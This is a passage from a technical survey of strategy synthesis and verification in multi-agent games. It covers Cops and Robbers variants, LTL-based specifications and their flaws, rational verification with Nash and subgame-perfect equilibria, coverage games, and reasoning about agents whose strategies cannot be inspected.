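The method fails for agents with full information because such an agent could respond differently depending on which train moved first, so the two orders would no longer be equivalent. In this one respect, partial information makes verification easier.

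### Repairing a strategy that relies on too much information

Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, start from a strategy that wins with full information, which is fast to compute. This strategy usually contains conflicts, which are pairs of states that look the same to the agent but are assigned different moves. Their algorithm goes through each group of lookalike states and changes the moves to remove conflicts, without adding to the states the strategy can lead to. It then looks for moves that leave the opponent fewer outcomes, without creating new conflicts. It repeats this until nothing improves or time runs out.

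If no conflicts remain, the result is a uniform winning strategy, which proves that the agent can win. Otherwise, the algorithm returns a "pretty good" strategy with some conflicts. This leaves open whether the agent can win, because the algorithm may have missed a uniform winning strategy.

The tests used random models and drones that measure air pollution. The drones' faulty GPS could not distinguish some places, and wind could blow them off course. The table compares the method with DominoDFS, an existing program that searches directly for uniform strategies. The time limit was 90 seconds.

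| Test | States | Repair gave a uniform strategy | DominoDFS found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, few lookalike states | 100 and 1,000 | 100% | Timed out |
| Random, many lookalike states | 100 and 1,000 | 10% | Timed out |
| One drone, 5 places | 330 | 60% | 90% |
| One drone, 10 places | 10,648 | 60% | Timed out |
| Two drones, 3 places | 667 | 60% | Not tested |
| Two drones, 5 places | 31,122 | 40% | Not tested |

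Each percentage comes from only ten models, and the tests left out models in which even an agent with full information could not win. Repair worked best when few states looked alike. DominoDFS did better on the small drone map, so it is worth trying both methods. Even when repair failed on the random models with many lookalike states, it removed about 40% of the conflicts. But an agent cannot carry out the conflicting parts of a strategy, so having fewer conflicts does not guarantee that the strategy will work.

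### Teammates as lookouts

An extra teammate can also supply information. In the game that Clarke and colleagues study, cops may share a vertex, and a cop who sees the robber tells the rest of the team. On a graph of 100 vertices, all adjacent to each other, one cop is enough if she can see one step away. If the cops cannot see the robber at all, the team needs 50. Even on trees, where a single cop with full sight always wins, a team that sees only one step away can need arbitrarily many cops.

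Catching the robber can take more cops than finding him. On a ring of four vertices, one cop who can see one step away can always find the robber, but catching him takes two cops.

If teammates may not share a vertex, a lookout also takes up room. On the earlier ring of five vertices, two robbers can both evade one cop under exclusive occupancy and the must-move and no-swap rules, but three cannot. Suppose robber A is blind, while robber B can see the cop and tells A which way she has stepped before the robbers move.

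A has no winning strategy alone, even if he knows where the cop starts. He learns nothing new during the chase, so his strategy amounts to a fixed route, and some sequence of moves by the cop defeats it. He has to start two steps away from her. If she first steps one way around the ring and he then steps the other way, he ends the round either on her vertex or next to it. If he is next to it, she catches him on her next move.

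With B's reports, A can always step around the ring in the same direction as the cop, and both robbers stay free. A therefore loses alone, A and B win together, and any team of three loses.

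## How would the proposed Cops and Robbers framework work?

Most of the games so far had their own rules and algorithm. In 2025, Fishell and colleagues proposed one framework for many of them, with a shared formula for the basic rules and a shared method for finding strategies. They hope the method will also work for hide and seek, capture the flag and warehouse robots. Their paper is a research vision with definitions, formulas and a plan, but no program or experiments. No published follow-up appears to have carried out the plan by December 2026.

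### One base formula and many variants

The games take place on a grid of open cells, walls and safe zones. The team whose strategy we want is the system, and the other team is the environment. The base formula, Φ, joins the following requirements with "and".

| Part of Φ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ¬CopsCollide, G ¬RobbersCollide | No two teammates ever share a cell |
| G ¬CopsSwitch, G ¬RobbersSwitch | No two teammates ever swap places |
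| G (CopsMove ∧ RobberMove), G (Move → X NewVertex) | Everyone moves to a different cell on every turn |
| G ¬RobberCaught | No cop ever catches a robber |
| G (¬Adjacent → neither knows the other's position) | A cop and a robber can locate each other only when adjacent |

For each variant, the designer adds a constraint ψ to Φ, giving Φ ∧ ψ. If everyone can see everything, the designer omits the last row. If the cops are the system, F RobberCaught replaces G ¬RobberCaught.

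A strategy that satisfies Φ ∧ ψ also satisfies Φ. So if no strategy satisfies Φ on an arena, none satisfies any variant Φ ∧ ψ there, and a solver can skip those variants.

### The safe-zone game

In the main variant, the robbers must alternate forever between two safe zones, where the cops cannot reach them. A robber may spend at most two turns in a zone, and after leaving one he must visit the other before he returns. The added formulas are:

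- **G F (Zone1 ∨ Zone2):** the robber is in a safe zone again and again, forever.
- **G (Zone1 → F Zone2):** after every visit to zone 1, he eventually visits zone 2.
- **G (Zone → (X ¬Zone ∨ X X ¬Zone)):** he is outside again within two turns.
- **G ((Zone1 ∧ X ¬Zone1) → (¬Zone1 U Zone2)):** after leaving zone 1, he stays out of it until he reaches zone 2.
- **G ¬CollideWithWall:** he never walks into a wall.

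The second and fourth formulas also have versions with the zones exchanged.

The fourth formula contains a mistake. On the robber's last turn in zone 1, the part before the arrow is true, so ¬Zone1 U Zone2 must hold from that same turn. This requires him to be outside zone 1 already, unless he is in both zones at once. A lone robber therefore violates the specification whenever he leaves a zone. The third formula forces him to leave, so no strategy can win the game as printed, even if the cops do nothing. Writing X (¬Zone1 U Zone2) fixes this. The formulas also do not keep the cops out of the safe zones, so the arena has to do that.

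With the correction, crowding can occur even without cops. Suppose the arena is a row of six cells, with zone 1 on cells 1 and 2 and zone 2 on cells 5 and 6. One robber can walk back and forth between cells 2 and 5 forever. Two robbers cannot pass each other, so the one behind can enter zone 2 only when the one in front is on cell 6. The one in front has to enter and leave through cell 5, so it spends three turns in the zone. Both robbers could start in zone 2, but they could never both visit it again.

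Safe zones can help robbers by giving them a refuge, but with full information they increase the need for memory. A robber then has to remember which end he visited last, like the courier on the three-vertex path. Fishell and colleagues instead expect safe zones to make the game solvable, because robbers can rest there and need not remember a long history of moves.

The framework also allows infinite grids, where a function computes whether a cell is a wall. Each robber's program reads only an N by N window around him. The robbers share their windows, but they cannot see a cop who is outside all of them, even though Fishell and colleagues call this a perfect-information game.

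### Limited sight, shared views and maps

In the limited-sight games, an agent sees walls and other agents only within R steps. Robbers always know where the safe zones are but forget everything else that they no longer see. When the cops are the system, one of two further rules applies:

- **Map memory:** G ((InZone ∧ WallSeen) → G WallRemembered). A cop who has seen a wall remembers it forever.
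- **Information sharing:** G (CopsWithinR → ShareView). Cops within R steps of each other share everything they see.

Fishell and colleagues predict that these rules will reward moves that look counterproductive. For example, a cop might turn away from a robber to explore the map or meet a teammate.

The proposed framework uses map memory only on finite grids, to limit the number of states. Even then, a 10 by 10 map has 3^100 possible states, or about 5 × 10^47, if each cell can be "wall", "open" or "not yet seen". The framework uses information sharing only on infinite grids, because on a small grid the cops would soon see almost everything.

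The line about knowledge in Φ causes problems in these games. If R is at least 2, a cop can see a robber who is not adjacent, which the line forbids. A cop can also deduce where a robber is without seeing him, as on the ring of five vertices. If the robbers are the system, that deduction violates their specification even though nobody has been caught. It would be better to leave this line out and limit each program's input, which Fishell and colleagues also do.

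They also suggest that, without the two extra rules, the cops' limited-sight game would mirror the robbers' game. But with partial information both sides may lack a winning strategy, so a solver that finds none for the robbers would have to check separately whether the cops have one.

### Separating the two teams' duties

When the robbers are the system, they must make all of Φ true, including the rules for the cops. A cop can therefore defeat them by standing still, because that violates G CopsMove. If the cops are the system, a robber can defeat them in the same way. Taken literally, the formulas mean that neither team has a winning strategy, although one team always does in a game with full information. The problem disappears if the arena makes illegal moves impossible, but then Φ does not need those rules.

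The usual solution is to write the opponent's duties as an assumption:

G CopsObeyRules → G (RobbersObeyRules ∧ ¬RobberCaught)

Winkler (2025) gives a small example of this form in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)*. Alice must set today's limit on computing resources above tomorrow's use, which she does not yet know. In general, no limit is safe. But if she can assume use rises by at most 2 units a day, any limit more than 2 units above today's use is safe.

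Maderbacher and Bloem use the same form for a robot that must keep visiting both ends of a track, an example that resembles a safe-zone game with wind instead of cops. They assume that the wind blows in each direction again and again, and require the robot to keep reaching both ends only if it does. Specifications of this form are also much easier to solve than general LTL specifications. In the finite case, the number of backward steps grows only quadratically.

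An assumption can also create unintended ways to win. With the formula above, the robbers win if the cops reach a position where they have no legal move, as three cops do on the star with three leaves. The designer has to decide whether such a position should count as a win for the robbers.

### From coordinates to yes-or-no choices

A direct LTL encoding needs yes-or-no variables for the contents of every cell. Fishell and colleagues propose storing each agent's position as two numbers instead. They use LTL modulo theories (LTLt), whose basic statements can be comparisons such as x < 2. On each turn, the opponent picks values for its variables, then the system picks values for its own.

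Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, show how to turn such a specification into ordinary LTL. In their example, the opponent picks a whole number x and the system picks a whole number y, under two rules:

- If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 on the next turn.
- If x ≥ 2, then y must be less than x on the same turn.

The opponent wins by picking 0 and then 2, because no whole number is greater than 1 and less than 2. If fractions are allowed, the system wins by always picking 1.5. The proposal uses real-valued coordinates, so it would need a rule to keep agents from standing between cells.

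Boolean abstraction solves the example in three steps.

1. Replace the comparisons x < 2, y > 1 and y < x with yes-or-no variables that the system sets. This alone gives the system too much freedom, because it could make y > 1 and y < x true on every turn.
2. Work out which combinations are possible after each kind of move by the opponent. If x is below 2, y > 1 and y < x cannot both be true. If x is 2, exactly one of them is true. Larger values of x only give the system more options, so the opponent can ignore them.
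3. Add these limits to the formula and give it to an ordinary LTL solver.

Rodríguez and Sánchez proved that the new formula is realizable exactly when the original is. The method works for any theory in which a solver can decide statements of the form "there are values such that, for all other values, ...". Linear arithmetic on whole numbers and arithmetic on real numbers both qualify.

The second step takes the longest. With L comparisons there are 2^L combinations, and a simple search has to test every set of combinations, which means 256 sets for three comparisons and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. A faster search, which uses each test result to rule out many other sets, took fewer than 15,000 queries and about seven minutes for one example with six comparisons. A group of 12 comparisons took almost two hours. The LTL solver then took less than seven seconds for each complete specification.

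The 2023 method only decides whether a strategy exists. Two later papers build on it, though neither is about Cops and Robbers. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (2024) extends the method to build controllers, and *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) applies the abstraction to safety shields, which block a system's unsafe actions.

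### The missing next position

The proposal's movement rule for an agent at (x, y) is

x − 1 < x < x + 1 or y − 1 < y < y + 1

This is true for all numbers, so it allows every move. A correct rule needs separate variables, x′ and y′, for the next position. For moves in eight directions on a grid of whole numbers, it would be

x − 1 ≤ x′ ≤ x + 1 and y − 1 ≤ y′ ≤ y + 1

together with a condition that the position changes. The "or" also has to become "and", because otherwise an agent could jump any distance along a row or column.

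The corrected rule compares values from two different turns. Rodríguez and Sánchez do not allow such comparisons, so their guarantee that the method always finishes no longer applies. Winkler's logic does allow them, but realizability is then undecidable, even for simple comparisons between whole numbers. Winkler's procedure gives only correct answers, but it may run forever. It also covers only plays that end, so it could suit cops who need one capture but not robbers who must stay free forever.

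On a finite grid, a designer can avoid comparing positions between turns by writing a rule for each coordinate value, such as G (x = 3 → X (2 ≤ x ≤ 4)). On a 10 by 10 grid, this takes about ten comparisons for each coordinate of each agent. Rules about captures and collisions link the agents' coordinates, so the abstraction has to handle many of these comparisons together. Two cops and a robber would need about 60 comparisons, while the largest group that Rodríguez and Sánchez tested had 12.

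Fishell and colleagues also considered temporal stream logic, in which a designer can state directly how a value changes from one turn to the next. They preferred LTLt because it makes it easier to state what must be true without specifying how to achieve it. Realizability in temporal stream logic is undecidable too.

### A manager for the team

The proposal coordinates several agents using the approach in *Synthesis of Coordination Programs from Linear Temporal Specifications* (Bansal, Namjoshi and Sa'ar, 2019). They describe each agent as a state machine and build a manager process to coordinate them. A public action happens only when both the agent and the manager are ready for it. An agent takes private actions alone, and the manager does not see them. The task is to build a manager that ensures the whole system never gets stuck and always satisfies a linear temporal logic (LTL) specification.

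Suppose an agent can begin with public action a₀ or a₁. After a₀ it repeats a₀ forever, and after a₁ it repeats a private action b forever. If the specification allows only finitely many b's, a manager that offers only a₀ succeeds. If a₀ could also lead to endless b's, and the manager could not influence this, no manager would succeed.

The method rewrites the specification in terms of public actions and passes it to an ordinary synthesis tool. Bansal and colleagues tested this on an arbiter that shares a resource between processes. With two processes, the first arbiter served one and ignored the other, which the specification allowed. Once they required every process to keep making requests, the new arbiter let the processes take turns.

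This took less than a second for two processes and about 57 seconds for three. With four, the automaton for the specification had 703 states even after simplification, while the synthesis tool's limit seemed to be about 250. Two agents on a 4 by 4 grid already have 256 joint positions, before counting whose turn it is or what the agents need to remember. Fishell and colleagues recognise that using this method directly would take too much computation, so they want to combine it with LTLt.

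Better synthesis tools would help. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), large reasoning models write candidate systems in a hardware description language, and a model checker returns counterexamples until a candidate is correct. This approach outperformed dedicated synthesis tools on the benchmarks of a 2025 competition. The benchmarks contained 1,586 specifications, 709 of which had not been classified as realizable or unrealizable.

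### One robber move through both tools

Suppose the cop is at (0, 0) and the robber is at (1, 1) on a 2 by 2 grid without diagonal moves. If the two tools worked together as planned, one round could go as follows.

1. The cop privately chooses a step, say to (1, 0), and then announces it through a public action.
2. Boolean abstraction reduces the robber's legal moves to two kinds: "caught", which means stepping to (1, 0), and "free and not next to the cop", which means stepping to (0, 1).
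3. The strategy picks the second kind, and a solver finds the coordinates that fit it, (0, 1).
4. The manager offers the robber only the public action "go to (0, 1)". The robber was also ready to go to (1, 0), but cannot do so unless the manager takes part.

The cop has to choose a move before announcing it. If the cop's possible moves were public actions, the manager could block the dangerous ones by not offering them, just as it blocked a₁. The proposal makes all positions public but does not explain how to prevent this blocking. Public positions would also defeat the purpose of the limited-sight games, because the manager could tell each robber where every cop is.

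In the second step, whether a move is legal depends on the robber's previous position, so this step must compare positions between turns, which Boolean abstraction doesn't allow. Coordination synthesis also requires each agent to have finitely many states, which rules out the infinite grids.

### A planner that plays the robber

*Domain Design for the Cops and Robbers Problem*, a 2026 paper by Little, Mann and colleagues, takes a different approach to the classic game, using automated planning software that can handle actions with several possible outcomes. Such a planner produces a policy, which gives an action for every situation that can arise. The paper includes a working program.

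The planner controls the robber. Each cop's move is an action that could take the cop to any vertex within reach, and the planner can neither predict nor choose which one. A valid policy has to work for all these outcomes, so it beats every possible strategy for the cops. If such a policy exists, k cops are not enough to guarantee catching the robber; otherwise, they are.

All pieces begin on an extra vertex outside the graph. The cops enter first, on any vertices, and the robber enters last, so one run covers every starting position.

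Planners need a goal to reach, but a robber who is never caught runs forever. Little and colleagues therefore let the game end unpredictably after any of the robber's moves, and the robber wins if he is free when it ends. A policy is valid only if winning remains possible from every situation it can lead to. A caught robber can no longer win, so a valid policy never allows a capture.

They ran the planner on complete collections of small graphs, using a laptop.

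| Graphs | Cops | Graphs on which the robber escapes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 853 connected graphs with 7 vertices | 1 | 450 | 38 minutes |
| The same graphs | 2 | 0 | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| 2,162 directed graphs with 6 vertices | 1 | 86 | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| The same directed graphs | 2 | 0 | 17 hours 56 minutes |

Of the 853 graphs, 403 have cop number 1 and the other 450 have cop number 2. (Some rows of the published table give the total as 835, presumably a misprint.) A robber who can move twice per turn escapes a single cop on 503 of these graphs, and a robber who can move three times escapes on 528.

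These games are very small. A game with one cop and one robber on seven vertices has only 98 configurations. The backward algorithm could label them almost instantly, while the planner averaged 2.6 seconds per graph. The planner's main advantage is that researchers can change the rules by editing a short description of the game.

Its verdict that the cops win is also less reliable than its verdict that the robber wins. Anyone can check a robber policy, but a verdict for the cops depends on the planner not having missed one. In one test, the robber could reach a safe ring of four vertices only by waiting for the cop to enter another branch of the graph and then turning back. The planner never found this plan. The verdict was still correct, because a cop who chased the robber immediately would have caught him, so no valid policy existed. But Little and colleagues could not rule out that the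 planner might miss a valid policy elsewhere. The backward algorithm does not have this weakness.

The planner also avoids the proposal's confusion over duties. Each action has conditions that must hold before an agent can take it, so a cop cannot defeat the robber by breaking a rule. A designer could likewise forbid robbers from moving onto a teammate's vertex and enforce the must-move rule by removing the option to wait. The program accepts several robbers, but Little and colleagues did not test these rules, so their results are not evidence about crowding.

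## What can be verified when agents have goals of their own?

So far, a guarantee has usually had to hold even if everyone outside the team tries to make it fail, which can be too strict. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose first duty is to avoid killing anyone. If all the other drivers might be conspiring to kill its passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage. But real drivers want to reach their own destinations, and a crash would prevent that. Rajasekaran and Vardi also argue that assuming pure hostility is unreasonable when each agent has its own goal, because two agents may cooperate at one moment and compete at the next.

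### A robot in the doorway

Suppose the arena is a star with a doorway at its centre and three leaves: a store, an office and a charging room. Robot 1 starts in the store and wants to reach the office. Robot 2 starts in the doorway and wants to reach the charging room. They take turns, with robot 2 going first, and on each turn a robot may wait or step to a neighbouring empty vertex.

A hostile robot 2 could stay in the doorway forever, so the ATL formula ⟨⟨Robot1⟩⟩ F InOffice is false. But robot 2 would then never charge. To take its goal into account, we can give each robot an LTL goal and look only at Nash equilibria, in which no robot that misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own strategy.

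Robot 1 reaches the office in every equilibrium of this game. Robot 2 can enter the charging room on its first move, whatever robot 1 does, so it gets there in every equilibrium. When robot 2 arrives, the doorway is empty and robot 1 moves next. If robot 1 is still in the store, it can step into the doorway, which traps robot 2 in the charging room, and then step into the office. If robot 1 never reached the office, it would have a better strategy, so the combination of strategies would not be an equilibrium.

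*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of question, whether a property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them, under the name rational verification. A correct answer requires the right goals in the model. If robot 2 wanted to guard the doorway instead of charging, robot 1 would never get through.

### Searching for an equilibrium

When agents have goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), deciding whether a game has any equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, even with two agents. The problem is undecidable with partial information and more than two agents. Rajasekaran and Vardi warn that temporal logic goals can account for all of the complexity in such results, in which case we learn little from them about the interaction between the agents.

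Gutierrez and colleagues built a tool called EVE that works as follows.

1. Turn each agent's goal into an automaton and combine the automata with the system. Every position now has one number for each agent, and an agent meets its goal if its own numbers satisfy the winning condition of a parity game.
2. Choose a set of winners, the agents that will meet their goals. The rest are losers.
3. For each loser, find its punishment region, which is the set of positions from which all the other agents together can keep it from its goal.
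4. Remove every position outside any loser's punishment region, and every joint move that a loser could turn into an escape from its region by changing its own action.
5. Search what remains for an endless play that meets all the winners' goals. If there is none, try another set of winners.

A play that survives this search gives an equilibrium in which all the agents follow that play. If a loser departs from it, the others switch to punishing that agent. The winners have nothing to gain by changing their strategies.

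In the doorway game, the only set of winners that works contains both robots. Robot 2 can't be a loser, because robot 1 can't keep it from charging. If robot 1 were a loser, the play would have to stay in robot 1's punishment region, but the play leaves that region as soon as robot 2 enters the charging room.

EVE checks whether a property holds in some equilibrium by requiring it in step 5. It checks whether the property holds in every equilibrium by searching for an equilibrium that violates it. If the game has no equilibrium, this search finds nothing and the answer is "yes", so an engineer should first check that an equilibrium exists.

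With n agents there are 2^n possible sets of winners, and the combined system also grows with every goal. Gutierrez and colleagues measured the effect on servers that store copies of the same data. Each server alternates between serving clients and exchanging updates with the others, and its goal is to keep returning to update mode. The property in the "every equilibrium" column is that at least one server keeps returning to its clients. PRALINE and MCMAS are older tools. The time limit was two hours.

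| Servers | States | EVE: does an equilibrium exist? | EVE: does the property hold in every equilibrium? | PRALINE: does one exist? | MCMAS: does one exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 12.7 minutes |
| 6 | 64 | 17 seconds | 5.6 minutes | 4.3 minutes | Timed out |
| 7 | 128 | 3.4 minutes | Timed out | 86 minutes | Timed out |
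| 8 | 256 | 78 minutes | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

Going from seven servers to eight doubled the number of states but made EVE's existence check 23 times slower. On a voting protocol with eight agents and only nine states, the same check took less than three minutes. EVE spends most of its running time building the combined system in step 1.

The tools can also give different answers about whether an equilibrium exists. In EVE, an agent's strategy can depend on the other agents' actions, while in PRALINE and MCMAS it can depend only on the states the game visits. In one game with three agents, EVE found an equilibrium and the other two tools reported that there was none.

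Another test applied the must-move rule to two robots that start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles. Each robot's goal is the other's starting corner. On one 4 by 4 map, no equilibrium gets both robots to their goals without a collision, because only one of them has somewhere safe to step back and forth while the other passes. On a second map, both robots have such a place, and a safe equilibrium exists.

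### What an added agent can change

Suppose a third robot joins the doorway game, starting in the office and wanting to stay there forever. It can do this by waiting, so it stays there in every equilibrium, and exclusive occupancy keeps robot 1 out. The game still has equilibria, such as the one where robot 2 goes to charge and the other two wait. Robot 1 reaches the office in every equilibrium with two robots but in none with three.

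Adding an agent can also remove all of a game's equilibria, or create one in a game that had none. In the following game, every agent chooses once, simultaneously and without randomizing.

- **Agent 1** picks 0 or 1 and wants its number to match the one on a display. The display shows 0 if agent 2 is absent.
- **Agent 2** sets the display to 0 or 1 and wants the numbers to differ.
- **Agent 3** can switch on a lamp and wants it on. If the lamp is on, agents 1 and 2 are satisfied whatever the numbers are. Without agent 3, it stays off.

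| Agents present | Is there an equilibrium? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Agent 1 picks 0 |
| 1 and 2 | No | Whichever agent misses its goal could reach it by changing its number |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Agent 3 switches on the lamp, which satisfies everyone |

Some tools can only test whether an equilibrium exists. To use them to check whether a property φ holds in some equilibrium, Gutierrez and colleagues add a pair of agents like the first two, each of which picks a number. One has the goal "φ, or the numbers match" and the other "φ, or the numbers differ". Wherever φ fails, one of the two would want to change its number, so the new game has an equilibrium exactly when φ holds in some equilibrium of the old one.

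Agents 1 and 2 have no equilibrium because they choose simultaneously. If they took turns, the second to choose could always achieve its goal and the first could not prevent it, so the game would have an equilibrium. Brice notes that for a broad class of goals, including all LTL goals, turn-based games in which each agent either wins or loses always have an equilibrium. Adding an agent to such a game can change which equilibria exist, but the game will still have at least one.

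### Threats that nobody would carry out

Some equilibria depend on implausible threats. In Brice's example, Adélaïde and then Barthélémy each choose whether to sign a document, and they earn money only if both sign. It is an equilibrium for both to sign, but also for both to plan never to sign, since neither can earn anything by changing strategy alone. The second equilibrium depends on Barthélémy refusing even after Adélaïde has signed, when signing would earn him money.

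A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out because it requires the agents' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that those strategies would never produce. Only the equilibrium in which both sign is subgame-perfect. EVE's punishments can be implausible in the same way, because the tool does not check whether carrying them out would prevent the punishers from achieving their own goals.

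Brice studies a slightly different form of rational verification, which is to check whether a given strategy for one agent, the leader, achieves the required result against every rational response by the others. For turn-based games with parity goals, this problem is coNP-complete under both Nash equilibria and the stronger notion of subgame-perfect equilibria, so a strategy that fails the check always has a short counterexample. The complexity is far below doubly exponential time because parity goals are given as numbers on the positions, with no LTL formula to translate.

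Brice also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives each agent a result within set limits. Researchers previously knew only that it was NP-hard and solvable in exponential time. If each agent's goal is instead to keep a store of energy from running out, rational verification is undecidable for both kinds of equilibrium.

Brice identifies another limit, which he calls the "temptation of chaos". When each agent wants to maximize its average reward over an endless play, some games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. The agents responding to a leader's strategy then have no response that counts as rational, so any claim about all their rational responses is true simply because there are none. In one example, the leader's strategy is guaranteed to earn more than 1 under the usual definition, even though the leader always receives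 0.

He solves this by considering the responses that come closest to being rational. He allows each agent to forgo a gain of up to ε, and proves that there is always a smallest ε for which an equilibrium exists. In the example, the smallest ε is 1, and the false certificate disappears. The corrected problem is somewhat harder, but an algorithm that can get the answer to any NP problem in one step can solve it in polynomial time.

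### Many equilibria, or none in practice

A game can have many equilibria, and the agents may never reach any of them. Suppose two cars are driving straight at each other, and each driver must swerve left or right at the same moment. They pass safely if both go to their own left or both go to their own right, and these are the only two equilibria. So "the cars do not crash" holds in every equilibrium. But if one driver expects the first equilibrium and the other expects the second, they crash.

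Checking every equilibrium deals with the first half of the problem, because the result then doesn't depend on which equilibrium the agents choose. Subgame perfection also helps by ruling out some implausible equilibria. Neither helps the drivers, whose plans are each sensible but don't fit together. A convention would help them. EVE can detect that an equilibrium exists and construct its strategies, which a designer could then publish or install in the agents. No agent would then have a reason to depart from the plan on its own. When agents choose independently, a property that holds in every equilibrium is much weaker evidence about what they will do.

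An agreed plan may be unstable if several agents can change strategy together. An agent that has already met its goal could also harm others without harming itself. For protocols between agents that do not trust each other, Brice recommends strong secure equilibria, in which no coalition can harm another agent without also harming one of its own members. With parity goals, deciding whether such an equilibrium exists within set limits is PSPACE-complete. Gutierrez and colleagues defend Nash equilibrium only as a natural starting point.

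### When each job needs only one agent

Sometimes all the agents belong to one owner, who wants them to meet a list of objectives between them. *Coverage Games* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2026) models this as a game between a Coverer, who operates k agents, and a Disruptor. All the agents start on the same vertex of a graph. The Coverer chooses where an agent goes next from some vertices, and the Disruptor chooses from the others. A typical objective is to visit a given set of vertices again and again, as a security patrol might. The Coverer wins if every objective is met by at least one agent.

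Each agent plays a separate game against the Disruptor, which must use the same strategy against all of them. Agents may share a vertex, and one agent's moves never affect what another can do. So if k agents can win, k + 1 agents can too, whatever the extra agent does.

If there are at least as many agents as objectives, the Coverer can give each objective its own agent. The problem then splits into two-player games, one for each objective. If the Coverer can win all of them, the agents together meet every objective. If the Disruptor can win one of them, the same strategy stops every agent, however many there are, from meeting that objective. An algorithm can solve all these games in polynomial time. The problem is also solvable in polynomial time with a single agent, which has to meet every objective itself.

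Between these extremes, each agent may have to take on several objectives, and the Coverer cannot always divide them in advance. In one example, two agents must cover red, green and yellow. They start where they can visit all three colours, but the Disruptor can send them to either of two junctions.

| Junction | One branch | Other branch |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red and green | Yellow |
| Second | Red | Green and yellow |

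The agent that covers green must also cover red at the first junction but yellow at the second. The agents therefore stay together and keep visiting all three colours until the Disruptor sends them to a junction, and then they split up.

Kupferman and Shenwald's algorithm guesses the places where the team can safely split up and checks each guess by solving coverage games with fewer agents and objectives. As long as the Disruptor can keep the agents away from such places, a single agent must be able to meet every objective alone. Deciding whether the Coverer can win is PSPACE-complete in general and NP-complete if the number of agents is fixed. If the number of objectives is fixed, it takes polynomial time.

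A game with two agents and three objectives can also leave both sides without a winning strategy. Suppose each agent first chooses between two vertices. The Coverer picks "up" or "down" at the first vertex, and the Disruptor picks at the second. The objectives are to have some agent go up, some agent go down, and some agent pass through the Disruptor's vertex. The Coverer has to send one agent to each vertex, but it cannot guarantee a win because it must send the first agent the opposite way to the second without knowing which way the Disruptor will choose. The Disruptor cannot guarantee a win either, because for any fixed choice it makes, some pair of agents would cover all three objectives. With a third agent, the Coverer wins by sending one up, one down and one to the Disruptor's vertex.

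These results do not apply to robots that move around the same building and are not allowed to share a vertex, because an extra robot can get in the way, as robot 3 did by staying in the office.

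## What can be verified when an agent's strategy cannot be inspected?

Most of the methods so far compute a strategy or start from a written one. Neither is possible if a robot belongs to another company, or if its strategy is a neural network that nobody can read as a set of rules. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) studies what a designer can prove when only the robot's moves are visible.

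In one model, a manager gives each agent a task and some information about the others, but doesn't control how the agent carries out the task. The manager specifies the set of strategies each agent might choose. How an agent makes its decisions doesn't matter, so the agent could be a learned system.

### Specifying a set of strategies

Each agent controls its own yes-or-no variables and sets them once per round. The designer decides which agents move together and which move first. Every agent sees all the moves in earlier rounds, so this framework avoids the undecidability that comes with separate views. It uses two kinds of expression:

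- **Enforce₁(φ)** is the set of agent 1's strategies that make the LTL goal φ true whatever the others do.
- **Enforce₁(φ, Θ)** is the set of agent 1's strategies that make φ true as long as each other agent uses a strategy from the set that the assumption Θ gives for it.

For example, suppose robot 2 controls a door and robot 1 wants to go through it. In each round, robot 2 first decides whether the door is open, and then robot 1 decides whether to enter. Their specifications are:

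α₂ = Enforce₂(G F Open)

α₁ = Enforce₁(F Enter ∧ G (Enter → Open), α₂)

Robot 2 must open the door again and again, forever. Robot 1 must eventually enter, but never while the door is closed. It may assume that robot 2 follows α₂. Robot 1 can succeed by waiting until the door is open and then entering.

Without the assumption, robot 1 has no winning strategy, because robot 2 might keep the door closed forever. Aminof and colleagues remark that, in general, the more strategies the other agents may use, the fewer strategies may work for a given agent, and eventually none may be left. The number of agents stays the same here, unlike in the crowding effect. But adding an agent can have the same effect if nobody knows what it will do. For example, if a third robot can lock the door and may use any strategy, robot 1 again has no winning strategy.

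An assumption about robot 2 can also be too strong. If no strategy for robot 2 satisfies it, every strategy for robot 1 counts as successful. A designer should therefore first check that such a strategy for robot 2 exists, just as they should check that an equilibrium exists.

Assumptions can be nested. For example, robot 1 may assume something about what robot 2 assumes about robot 1, and either may be mistaken. The group's earlier framework, presented in *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025), allowed only one agent to make assumptions about its peers.

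### From strategies to traces

A trace records the value of every variable in every round. An observer sees a trace but not the strategies that produced it. Aminof and colleagues therefore replace each set of strategies with the set of traces that those strategies could produce. They show that a strategy achieves φ under an assumption exactly when it guarantees the following against every opponent:

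*If the others' allowed strategies could have produced this trace, then φ holds.*

To see why, suppose the strategy achieves φ under the assumption, and a play produces a trace that the others' allowed strategies could have produced. The agent's strategy would have produced the same trace against those allowed strategies, so the trace satisfies φ. Conversely, if the others use allowed strategies, every trace meets the "if" condition, so the guarantee gives φ.

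An algorithm can now use automata that read one trace at a time. It works outward from the innermost assumption, building an automaton for the traces each assumption allows and using that automaton in the next assumption.

Some traces may satisfy an agent's goal even though none of its allowed strategies could produce them. Suppose robot 1 has to choose before robot 2 does, and its only goal is never to enter while the door is closed. If we assume nothing about robot 2, robot 1's only safe strategy is never to enter. A trace in which robot 1 enters while the door happens to be open therefore satisfies the goal, but no allowed strategy could have produced it.

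### Four tasks

Aminof and colleagues solve four problems, shown here for the original example, in which robot 2 moves first.

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Which strategy could robot 1 use? | Wait until the door is open, then enter |
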